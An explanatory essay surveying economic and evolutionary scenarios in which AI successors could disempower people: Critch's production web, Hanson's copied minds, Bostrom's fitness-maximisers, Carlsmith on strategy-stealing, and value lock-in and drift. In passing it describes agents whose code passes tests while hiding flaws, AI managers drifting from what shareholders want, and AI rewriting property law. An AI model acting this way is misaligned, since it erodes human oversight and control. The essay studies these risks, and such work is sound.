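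Experiments on present AI systems offer a little evidence about whether they could fill the empty roles. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes agents that needed energy to keep operating and could earn it through productive work. Without economic instructions, they exchanged resources, temporarily supported one another and negotiated over opportunities. But the experimenters had created the scarcity and provided the chances to produce, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about trade. The results don't show that such agents could run mines and power stations for decades.

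AIs could also weaken the link between production and human wants even while people still have money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that an AI shopping for someone may misjudge what that person wants. If many AIs err in the same direction, prices stop reflecting human preferences, and producers respond to the AIs' mistakes. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should serve people by providing what their purchases show they want, but this would leave out anyone with nothing to spend.

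### Machines that favour their own kind

Competition might reduce human consumption to nothing even if people still owned every firm and controlled the power supply. Ely and Szentes (2024) model such an economy mathematically in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Each machine makes some number of copies of itself and uses its remaining capacity to produce consumer goods. The best machine for people makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. In the model, a software error then produces a machine that makes slightly more than one.

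If buyers can tell exactly how each machine behaves, the price of the faulty kind falls, so firms give it less electricity and it never spreads. But if buyers judge machines by even slightly unreliable signals of their performance, the market can't stop a small enough fault from spreading. A smaller fault gives a machine less of a reproductive advantage, but the market's penalty for it shrinks far faster. A machine that makes 1.01 copies per generation would have about a million descendants after 1,400 generations if nothing limited its growth. Ely and Szentes proved that their model has only one stable outcome, in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. Because the supply of electricity is fixed, the number of machines eventually stops growing too.

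The proof holds only for an economy with those rules. An economist's comment on an earlier draft, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution as *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggested adding rising costs, which could stop machines from reproducing indefinitely, and a wider range of contracts for controlling them. Outside the market, people could also inspect machines, as they inspect food and aircraft, or forbid them to copy themselves. The model is still useful against the belief that ownership and an off switch are enough, because its owners have both and lose everything when they can't tell which machines to switch off.

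### Energy, food and human "parasites"

What stays scarce in a machine economy would largely determine whether people are merely unimportant or destitute. Pueyo argues that very advanced technology would turn most shortages into a shortage of energy. With enough energy, firms could recover metals scattered in waste or seawater and manufacture substitutes for timber or fish. Waste heat would eventually limit how much energy even fusion could supply.

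Greater efficiency might not leave more energy for people. Suppose firms halve the energy they need per unit of output, and lower costs lead them to produce three times as much. Their energy use rises by half. Economists call this the rebound effect, and Pueyo expects an extreme version where firms maximise growth and few laws restrain them. This would cause vast ecological disruption.

Bostrom had suggested that in an astronomically rich economy, even a minute share of the wealth would make people rich. Pueyo replies that a minute share would buy very little if data centres and farms competed for the same land and power. The reply is correct for food and energy, as the two-firm example shows, but it doesn't apply to goods that AI makes cheap. A person might therefore be able to afford excellent medical advice but not food. Korinek reaches a similar view by a different route, arguing that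 the danger to people comes from the scarcity of things nobody can reproduce, such as land. In the later lecture, he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices.

Pueyo also compares people who live off automated firms to parasites, which take resources from organisms more capable than themselves. Parasites generally die at high rates and survive by reproducing intensively, which human owners couldn't do, so he thinks their income would be unstable. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because parasites are common in nature and have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Human owners also have courts, contracts and a hand in designing the firms they would depend on, which parasites have never had with their hosts.

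### Pueyo's remedy

The thought experiment assumes what Pueyo calls neoliberal policy, under which governments mainly create and support markets. He doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough, partly because nobody knows how to write rules for such varied software and partly because firms increasingly shape what people want. He therefore proposes degrowth, which would reduce the economy's use of energy and materials and put redistribution, democracy and sufficiency ahead of expansion. Customers and governments would favour firms that pay good wages and use few resources, so these practices would help firms compete. Pueyo hopes that the rich will support degrowth once they realise that AI could replace them too.

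The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds almost the opposite view, that an open free market gives the best chance of aligning AI with human interests. Many economists also reject degrowth because growth reduces poverty and pays for cleaner technology. Pueyo's remedy also might not survive competition between countries. If one country adopted it and others didn't, the others would soon have larger economies and more advanced AI. Pueyo recognises this and calls for democratic control of global markets, but that would require cooperation that competition makes difficult. Someone could accept his diagnosis that markets might stop serving people, but prefer to tax automated firms or put them under public ownership.

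### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even of economies that have taxes, regulations and elections. Firms that insist on human approval for decisions fall behind firms that don't. Schools and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon make worthless, which makes people still less competitive. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, and AI companies can use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.

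In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the supply chains they depend on stop being profitable. Firm A's shareholders would be relatively disempowered until energy prices rose, and absolutely disempowered afterwards.

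Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines how an economy could stop serving people. Companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. People receive cheap goods and the remaining workers get generous retirement packages, so nobody can show in court that the firms do harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are certain that the companies don't serve them, they depend on the web too much to stop it. It eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need.

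Critch tells the story three ways. Engineers lose their jobs before managers in one version, and banks automate successfully in another, but competition leads to the same end in all three. He compares this to a group that reaches a restaurant even if one person wanders off and another takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't help much, because a rival would take its place. Critch credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier name for such a network, the "ascended economy".

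The least convincing part of the story is that owners lose control. If every AI manager served its shareholders, it would warn them as food ran short and put their survival ahead of another factory. Competition explains why such a manager would invest heavily, but not why it would neglect its shareholders. This could happen if boards told their AIs to stop consulting them, because a firm that waits for approval loses deals. Small departures from what shareholders want could then accumulate unnoticed. So the story requires both competition and some failure to make AIs do what their owners want, though the AIs need not rebel.

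*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI, or unrest could disrupt the supply of chips and power. Such events might delay these scenarios for decades, but would prevent them only if the new restrictions lasted.

### Waste or inheritance

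All these accounts treat the resources that machines absorb as a loss to people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a way to measure the loss and then ask whether it is a loss at all. They start from the gap between the work AI agents can do and the work people can check. An agent may produce code that passes every test but contains a serious flaw. Catalini and colleagues represent the total of such misdirected activity as

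X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) L_a

L_a is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the fraction of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 units of work, with s_v at 0.6 and τ at 0.9, 4 units are misdirected. If s_v falls to 0.2 and τ to 0.5, the misdirected amount rises to 40 units.

This activity competes with human consumption, C_Y, for the economy's output Y. Whatever remains after both of them, and after wear on existing capital, adds to the capital stock K_G:

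change in K_G = Y − C_Y − X_A − δ_K K_G

Suppose output is 100, people consume 70 and wear uses up 20 of capital. When X_A is 4, capital grows by 6. When X_A is 40, capital shrinks by 30, and people would have to cut consumption to 40 to stop the decline. Official output could look excellent throughout, because it includes the misdirected work. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Hollow Economy" and expect it to end in a sudden crisis as hidden faults emerge. They think heavy investment in checking AI work could prevent it.

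Whether people should prevent it depends, in their framework, on a moral choice. They define total welfare as

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λV(X_A)] dt

U is the value of human consumption, V is the value of what the agents absorb, and r is the rate at which the formula discounts the future. λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI is a tool and what it absorbs is pure waste, which they call the parasite view (the reverse of Pueyo's comparison, in which people are the parasites). At 1, AIs are humanity's descendants and what they absorb is an inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the world worse, if the agents' gains were large enough.

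The formula shows that measuring output cannot settle the matter. λ combines two judgements, whether AIs can benefit from anything and whether they benefit from the output in question. Even someone who thinks AIs matter as much as people has little reason to count flawed code as good for the AI that wrote it. An agent that uses electricity to pursue a badly chosen target may gain nothing, as a person gains nothing from filling in a pointless form. The discount rate is a further moral choice. At r = 0.02, a benefit 500 years away counts for about one part in 22,000, so even with λ at 1 the formula would give almost no weight to a successor's distant future.

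### Whether property rights would protect people

If people kept secure ownership of land and firms, they could live on the income after their labour had lost its value. Hanson, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the locals to respect property. Robots would have a reason to maintain the law if they used the same law with each other as with people, and in a vast, rich economy even a modest income might be ample. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that enforcing contracts between generations is easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs and all their descendants will have good values.

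Some writers would let AIs own property too. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that under present law people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts, own things and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades, and either would lose the gains from future trades if it attacked. *The case for AI property rights* adds that AIs that owned property would hesitate to seize anyone else's, for fear that theirs would be taken next.

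These arguments are strongest while people have something that AIs can get only by trading. If machines do every job more cheaply, the most valuable thing many people have left may be land, which a stronger party can simply take. Property rights also don't have to cover everyone. Humans protect one another's land but take animals' habitats, and this hasn't weakened property law among humans. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay arguing that shares alone won't keep people in charge, notes that a powerful AI could remove or rewrite any property system it disliked.

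Taxing automated firms and distributing the proceeds depends on power in much the same way. Korinek expects that governments will have to shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, and eventually to taxing AI capital itself. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways to distribute the revenue, such as a universal basic income with limits on borrowing against future payments, so that people couldn't sign away their support. But a critic responding to *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power. There are few historical cases, and none involved all of humanity.

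The kind of property people own also matters. Shares and cash payments leave them exposed to rising food and energy prices, while people who own farmland and a power supply can keep using them whatever the price. One of Korinek's proposals, a "human reservation", would give people restricted property rights over some resources. If the owners could not sell or mortgage these resources, high bids from automated firms would not drive them off, though somebody would still have to enforce the reservation's boundary.

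## What competition between successors would select for

Once successors control most resources, they may compete with one another as well as with people. Most resources may then end up serving aims that were rare at first.

Bostrom set out this worry in his 2004 paper, arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He thinks the record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, all observers would still live on the remaining planets and look back on a long history of progress. And even if evolution was almost certain to produce minds, it could later eliminate them. Bostrom argues that nobody has strong grounds for ruling this out, though he doesn't predict it.

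### Mindless Outsourcers and All-Work-And-No-Fun

Both of his scenarios involve competition among advanced minds such as uploads, the digital copies of people. In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then buy time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hire an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and spread. Uploads who still do their own thinking are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. The remaining economy could be immensely sophisticated without containing anyone who feels anything.

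The weakest step in the argument is the one from outsourcing to the loss of consciousness. Bostrom compares the new complexes to companies and states, which most people believe feel nothing beyond what their members feel. But those members are conscious, and nobody knows whether a mind assembled from rented parts would be. He also allows that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly human-sized, for instance if a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, but he sees no reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or send much information to other brains.

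In Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and most other things people enjoy for their own sake. These activities helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but in the future the fittest way to live might be endless repetitive work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Such workers need not be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, notes and comments from an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, suggests that happiness might make minds work harder, in which case selection could preserve it. Happy workers would still lack nearly all of the activities listed above.

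### Why people are not already like this

Few people try to have as many descendants as they can. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted that would donate to sperm banks as often as possible. Evolution gave people other desires, such as for sex and for raising children, which kept families large before contraception but no longer do. Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium. He thinks that if technology stood still, later generations would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. Women among the Hutterites, a Christian group that opposes all birth control, have averaged nine children each.

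The rise in living standards over the past two centuries depends on the same mismatch. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and population has grown slowly because people want few children and children take about fifteen years to mature. An upload's copy is an adult from the start and already has its original's skills. If one upload's copies doubled in number every week, there would be 8 billion of them in under eight months, provided there were enough computers to run them. A few uploads who copied themselves freely could therefore transform the population, and Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would do so if they could. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every upload an income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

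### Whether display would save play and consciousness

People danced, joked and wrote poetry long before contraception, so the disequilibrium doesn't explain why they do these things. Biologists often explain such behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can survive with an enormous tail, so peahens have evolved to prefer large tails. If future minds also need to signal qualities that are hard to see, play or even consciousness might survive as a way of doing so.

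Bostrom can't rule out that display would continue among successors, but he finds it unlikely. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Advanced minds may also have less wasteful ways to prove what they are. Lenders today rely on bank statements more than on an applicant's expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need it to display its abilities. Even if display did continue, it might not be worth having. For example, rival chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth at ceremonies.

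The auditing argument is incomplete because an auditor can certify only what it knows how to measure. Creativity and loyalty might stay hard to verify for a long time, in which case minds that had them would still need to demonstrate them. But this would protect only the activities that happen to demonstrate such qualities well.

### Dying out, or holding a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they are conscious and spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake. Their rivals, fitness-maximisers, spend everything on growing and spreading. The rivals could drive the eudaemonic agents to extinction by taking what they own, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of total wealth kept falling.

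A small difference in growth is enough for the second outcome. Suppose fitness-maximisers start with 1 percent of all resources and grow continuously at 5 percent a year, while everyone else grows at 4 percent. After t years, the ratio of the fitness-maximisers' holdings to everyone else's is

(0.01 / 0.99) × e^(0.05t − 0.04t)

which reaches 1 when t = ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 years.

| Year | Fitness-maximisers' share | Everyone else's holdings, compared with the start |
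|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 230 | 9% | 10,000 times |
| 460 | 50% | 98 million times |
| 690 | 91% | 970 billion times |

The eudaemonic agents in this table become extremely rich even as their share of resources falls. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. But he also concedes that agents with no value in themselves can be useful on balance if they add more to the total than they take. His example is robots that own property and feel nothing. A falling share therefore matters only to the extent that the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have had the resources that the fitness-maximisers use.

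Growth at these rates can't last. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts (Ord's figure of 12 trillion is less up to date). If energy use rose in step with wealth, the two groups would need the Sun's whole output after about 700 years, when the fitness-maximisers would hold 92 percent of the wealth. Further growth would depend on new territory. A region that expands at constant speed in all directions for t years has a volume proportional to t³, so its growth rate is 3/t, which falls below 1 percent a year after 300 years and below 0.1 percent after 3,000.

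The limit on how fast territory can expand does not apply to copying. If a population grows by 1 percent a year from year 300, by year 1,000 it is about 1,100 times larger, while its territory is only 37 times larger. Each member then has about a thirtieth as much territory as before, so members must either stop copying themselves or learn to live on less.

Slower growth would also slow the change in shares, as long as nobody could seize what others already held. Suppose the contest began in year 300, with fitness-maximisers again holding 1 percent. If their territory grew at 3/t and everyone else's at four-fifths of that rate, the shares would become equal only after about 640,000 years. A race for unclaimed territory could end much sooner, because whoever arrives first may keep everything.

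### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, analyzes how unlimited copying would affect wages. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied whenever the copy could repay the loan for its hardware and still earn enough to find its life worth living. Even if most other lawyers refused these terms, she and her copies would keep accepting them until lawyers' pay fell to the lowest income she would tolerate. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be her copies. This result requires only that there be too many willing uploads for them to collude to keep wages up.

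He later gave Gizmodo a rule for the wage w in any kind of job done by copied minds, which he calls ems:

w = h + C/N + m

The wage of an em (an emulated human brain) covers the cost of renting and running its hardware, its share of the cost of training for the job, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. The training cost is split among all the trained copies, so a million dollars of training adds only one dollar to the cost of each of a million copies. Wages end up close to the cost of the hardware, far below what a human needs to live on.

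This poverty would come during an economic boom. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) notes that the world economy has been doubling about every fifteen years, held back because factories can add machines faster than societies can add skilled workers. If factories could make the workers too, the economy might double every month or faster, but the number of workers would keep up with it. Wages could even fall below what existing workers need to pay for their own upkeep. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, this might happen if artificial workers multiply faster than buildings and other ordinary capital, because each additional worker would have less to work with and add less to output.

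Selection would then act on what the copies want. Hanson expects it to favour the values that give a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, not those that produce the most copies. Uploads who copied themselves only for company would be numerous for a while and then run out of money. Those who disliked copying would keep their wealth, but their share of the total would shrink, leaving a lineage he describes as "rich but marginalized". The winners would give up any comfort that didn't pay for itself and would regard the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Investors would speed this up by lending to the candidates with the most extreme and adaptable values. In the summary of his later book *The Age of Em*, most uploads are temporary copies that exist for one short task.

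Hanson regards this world more kindly than most of his readers do. In a comment on *Superintelligence 18* he says that poverty isn't slavery, and that poor ems would be free of hunger, cold, pain and sickness, in surroundings that would look luxurious to us. Another reader replied that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose their jobs to ems who thought only about work. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is true, but it applies only to pleasures that cost almost nothing. A critic at Econlib (2016) raised a similar objection to Hanson's book, which often assumes that ems will behave as people typically do. The critic noted that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, and asked why they wouldn't choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

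Today's AI systems aren't based on brain scans, and the assumption that uploads will come before human-level AI now looks doubtful. The argument about wages doesn't depend on that assumption, because a company that has trained an AI can also run a million copies and spread the cost of training over all of them. The argument about values applies less well to AI, because an AI worker doesn't have to find its life worth living before somebody copies it.

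### Copying the winner's strategy

In the table above, fitness-maximisers win because the other group spends part of its income on music, philosophy or whatever else it values. If both groups earn 5 percent on their wealth, the slower one is spending a fifth of its income this way. It could postpone that spending until the competition was over. It would then also grow at 5 percent, and would keep its 99 percent share for as long as it continued to save everything.

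The strategy-stealing assumption, named after Paul Christiano's 2019 essay of the same title, is roughly that successors with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can do whatever their most successful rivals do. An agent that wants happy beings and one that wants paperclips would behave identically until the end, when each used its resources for its own purpose. The term comes from the mathematics of games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible.

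Agents with good values also don't have to do the work themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks biological people will be hopeless competitors in almost every job, but he separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values protect. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children don't have to be good at fighting, and neither do the children. People whose AIs competed on their behalf could in principle do as well as anyone.

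Eudaemonic agents may not need to deny themselves completely. If they spent only a tiny part of their income, they would fall behind very slowly, like Firm A with its 1 percent payout.

Agents may find it hard to know when the competition is over. Those that must match their rivals forever can never spend much on their own aims, and an outside observer would struggle to tell them from fitness-maximisers. They must also keep those aims through centuries of acting as though they had none. Bostrom proposes ending the competition with a singleton.

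### Where the strategy can't be copied

Carlsmith believes the assumption may well be false in important ways. He first sets aside a different problem, in which competition leaves all the competitors worse off. Two powers in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to reach an agreement, and better technology might help them keep it. A fitness-maximiser has no such reason. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even for paperclips, would hate to do the same, but it couldn't bargain for restraint, because the fitness-maximiser loses nothing it wants by burning the galaxy. The same problem would arise with weapons if attackers had the advantage and both sides had to keep building.

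Agents can also lose because of what they value. Those that refuse to lie or steal may lose to agents that are willing to. The most competitive way to run an economy might involve tyranny or great suffering, and anyone who objected to these in themselves would have to accept them or fall behind. Liberal societies have done well for a century or so, but Carlsmith considers that a small sample of the possible political systems. Agents that protect fragile biological people have a weak point that their enemies can attack. Agents that don't mind what their successors will value save the effort of checking. And agents that don't stop to think may act first, even when they would regret it on reflection.

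Of these handicaps, the ones that slow growth matter most over centuries. Keeping ten billion people safe and fed costs roughly the same every year, so it soon becomes a trivial expense in a growing economy. Refusing to exploit workers, or carefully checking every new generation of AIs, could reduce the growth rate itself, and that loss compounds, as in the table.

Carlsmith also points out that anyone arguing against the assumption gets to choose the rival, which weakens their case. Any given value system would lose to some other, but that other may never arise. Many bad agents would have scruples or dependants of their own. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. How much fitness-maximisers could gain in space depends on whether the first to reach a place can defend it with few resources. Carlsmith meets people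 who are confident of this, but doesn't share their confidence.

### How bleak a world of fitness-maximisers would be

Carlsmith thinks the winners may be more capable than grey goo, the mass of identical mindless replicators that writers often picture. He calls them locusts, though he has said he regrets the word because it makes them sound like pests. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems, and keep learning so they could outwit intelligent rivals. A simple replicator might spread for a time, but he expects cleverer competitors would eventually beat it.

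Their world would then contain a great many sophisticated minds, and its value would depend largely on what comes with sophistication. Carlsmith leaves open whether any agent with a working model of itself and its surroundings is conscious. If so, there would be a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful that sophistication brings pleasure, and he is not persuaded that efficient things are always beautiful, since missiles and factories mostly aren't. Cooperation might survive because it helps agents compete, but kindness to the weak often doesn't help. He sees one possible advantage over a universe filled with paperclips or with identical happy minds, which is that continuing competition might produce something more like an ecosystem, varied and always changing.

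Such a future would still have wars, and he suggests that people may see it as they see nature, which some find magnificent and others find full of suffering. He thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, though the power to impose that restraint also frightens him.

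He and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether efficiency favours whole minds or parts of minds. Selection for growth could produce either an economy of scheming, self-aware agents or one of rented modules, and no one yet has evidence about which is more efficient.

### Values that competition might preserve

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren Millidge, 2026) builds a more hopeful case on the fact that competition produced human kindness and curiosity. Plankton face some of the harshest competition on Earth, in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It suggests that a world of competing AIs could stay diverse, though diversity alone wouldn't make that world good.

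Millidge traces familiar values to problems that any competitors might face. Cooperative groups beat individuals that don't cooperate, and affection helps hold groups together. Play and curiosity make a learner explore, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Many animals show some of these drives, and AIs under similar pressures might develop them too, or invent their own versions of honour and liberalism.

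The case that competition would favor cooperation depends on agents having roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, a memory of who cheated, and the ability to communicate well enough to plan together. AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could remember every betrayal and perhaps read one another's code. Equality of power is less certain. Millidge observes that an agent can be stronger than any other and still weaker than all the others combined, so the others could form a coalition against it. AIs might also merge instead of trading. A growing super-mind would have to offer newcomers something they valued, but if it gave them influence in proportion to their bargaining power, a mind that brought 1 percent of the strength might get only 1 percent of the say.

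Competition doesn't always reward cooperation, even among equals. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues described earlier, users copied whichever agents earned the most, and in large groups the selfish agents took over. The result can depend on the number of competitors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a model by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI in which competition between states can preserve their citizens' welfare under some conditions, such as when there are only two states.

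A more basic objection is that cooperation under competition might be only a strategy. Suppose two agents may deal with each other many times, with a chance p of meeting again after each round. Each earns 3 points a round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. After any betrayal, both cheat in every later round. Staying honest earns an average total of 3/(1 − p), and cheating now earns 5 + p/(1 − p). Honesty earns more when p is above one half, so a purely selfish agent will stay honest at p = 0.6 and cheat at p = 0.4, while an agent that really cared about the other would stay honest at both.

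People became friends partly because neither their reasoning nor their genes could determine, in each situation, whether it was better to cooperate or defect. Millidge describes moral rules such as the ban on stealing as shortcuts for creatures that can't do this calculation, and accepts that AIs with enough computing power might dispense with them. Such AIs would still have something recognisable as civilisation, but they would constantly be calculating when to defect. If their rivals were equally clever, the calculation might take too much computing power, and AIs might keep the shortcuts.

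Genuine attachment could also be a competitive advantage. If AIs can inspect one another's minds, one that cares about its partners for their own sake is a safer ally than one that would leave for a better offer. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might use mind-scanning to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, and that some eudaemonic agents could survive a war over resources by joining the winning side this way. But they would have to bring something the coalition wanted, because cooperation within a group may do little for those outside it, as human cooperation has done little for chickens.

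## Whether successors could fix their values or govern their competition

Successors that didn't want competition to decide their future could try to make their own values permanent or change which values competition rewards. A successor's original values would last only if its stored goals survived copying, it kept learning without changing what it wants, and no rival displaced it. Engineers largely know how to protect stored data, but the other two conditions are much harder to meet.

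### Copying errors

A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1, but *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that error correction could preserve a detailed statement of an AI's goals for millions or even billions of years. The economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage this would take, and Finnveden worked out an example in the paper's online discussion.

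Suppose each bit has a chance p of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day, a rate reported for ordinary memory. The computer keeps N copies of every bit, where N is odd, and once a day resets them all to whatever value most of them have. It then loses a bit only if more than half of the copies flip on the same day. Over T days, the chance of this is about

T × C(N, k) × pᵏ, with k = (N + 1)/2,

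where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of N. The approximation works when the result is far below 1. With a single copy, each bit would flip five or six times on average in a billion years.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a billion years | Expected losses in a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly all |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million bits |
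| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 bits |

Five copies therefore give a 99.99 percent chance that the whole petabyte survives intact. An earthquake could destroy all five at once, so Finnveden also spread the data over five sites, for 25 copies in all. If each site had a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day and someone replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96 percent chance that at least one site was working at every moment for a billion years. Trammell wondered whether giving 96 percent of storage to backups would be a competitive handicap. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files would need so much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. Practical error-correcting codes also use much less space than whole copies, because they protect long blocks of data with a few extra check bits.

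The calculation covers only accidents, and it assumes that copies fail independently and that someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware. If an AI decides to revise its goals, it will save the revised version to all 25 copies, and the error correction will then protect that version. Perfect backups also don't help an AI whose rival has seized the data centres.

### Drift through learning and self-modification

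Goals would be easier to protect if an AI kept them in a file separate from everything it learns. People's values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that if advanced AIs are similar, new experiences might occasionally shift what they want. Today's language models have no separate file of goals either. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a core risk of agents that modify themselves is that they drift from what people originally intended.

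*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers gave coding agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and let them work on programming problems over many rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as wide when the values stayed fixed as when agents could rewrite them each round and keep the changes. On a preliminary reading, the rewritten values had become longer and more specific to the task, as one would expect if the task were gradually replacing the original values. But similar scores don't prove similar values, and editing a written statement is much easier than changing a trained model's goals.

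An institution could check whether its AIs' values have drifted by keeping the original AI in storage. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a hypothetical institution whose AIs enforce a constitution. As these AIs learn, the institution periodically reloads the original and asks it whether they still follow the constitution.

The original would probably notice crude changes, but it could miss an error that it shares. Wei Dai, in a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*, imagines a civilisation that aims to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new arrangement of matter would double the pleasure produced from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AIs, so they accept it and rebuild everything for the wrong purpose. More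 copies wouldn't help, because identical minds would all accept the same bad argument.

Finnveden replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different AIs review it. It could also keep all its AIs away from anything resembling ethics or philosophy, but Finnveden thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that technology could progress under such a ban, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

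### Rivals, and the case for a singleton

A successor whose values never changed could still lose to one with different values. The fitness-maximisers described earlier need only grow slightly faster than everyone else to outcompete them. Bostrom concludes that if uncontrolled evolution is leading to a terrible outcome, only a singleton could prevent that outcome.

He thinks trying to prevent dangerous variants from arising would fail. Accurate copying stops accidental mutations, but some agents may want to multiply from the start, and a single one that escapes notice could found a lineage that outgrows the rest. The alternative is to change what competition rewards, through taxes, subsidies or bans. If, as before, fitness-maximisers grow by 5 percent a year and eudaemonic agents by 4 percent, a yearly tax of 1 percent on the fitness-maximisers' wealth would make the two groups grow equally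 fast. A slightly higher tax would make the eudaemonic agents grow faster.

A smaller power that tried this would fall behind. If it spent the revenue on art and leisure, its economy would grow at 4 percent a year while an untaxed neighbour run by fitness-maximisers grew at 5. If the two economies started equal, the neighbour's would be about 18 times as large after 300 years. Fitness-maximisers could also avoid the tax by moving to the neighbour. A singleton has no neighbours, so it doesn't face this problem. A singleton needn't be a government in the usual sense. Bostrom would count even a widely shared moral code that could enforce itself.

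Markets alone probably wouldn't protect the way of life of eudaemonic agents. These agents could choose to hire and buy from one another, but any who paid extra to do so would bear the whole cost of a benefit they all shared. Those who paid would grow more slowly, so the demand that protected them would shrink. They would also have to recognise whom they were dealing with, which the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines couldn't do reliably.

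Bostrom thinks advanced minds could form permanent alliances. Such an alliance might become a singleton without conquest. If each new member made it stronger, outsiders would have a reason to join before their bargaining position got worse, and eventually nobody could challenge it. It would protect eudaemonic life only if enough of its strength came from members who wanted that. If Hanson is right that coordination becomes impossible once settlers have left for other stars, the alliance would also have to form before they leave.

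### How long an AI-run institution could last

A singleton run by AI might last far longer than any human government. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in a weak point of the series and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years.

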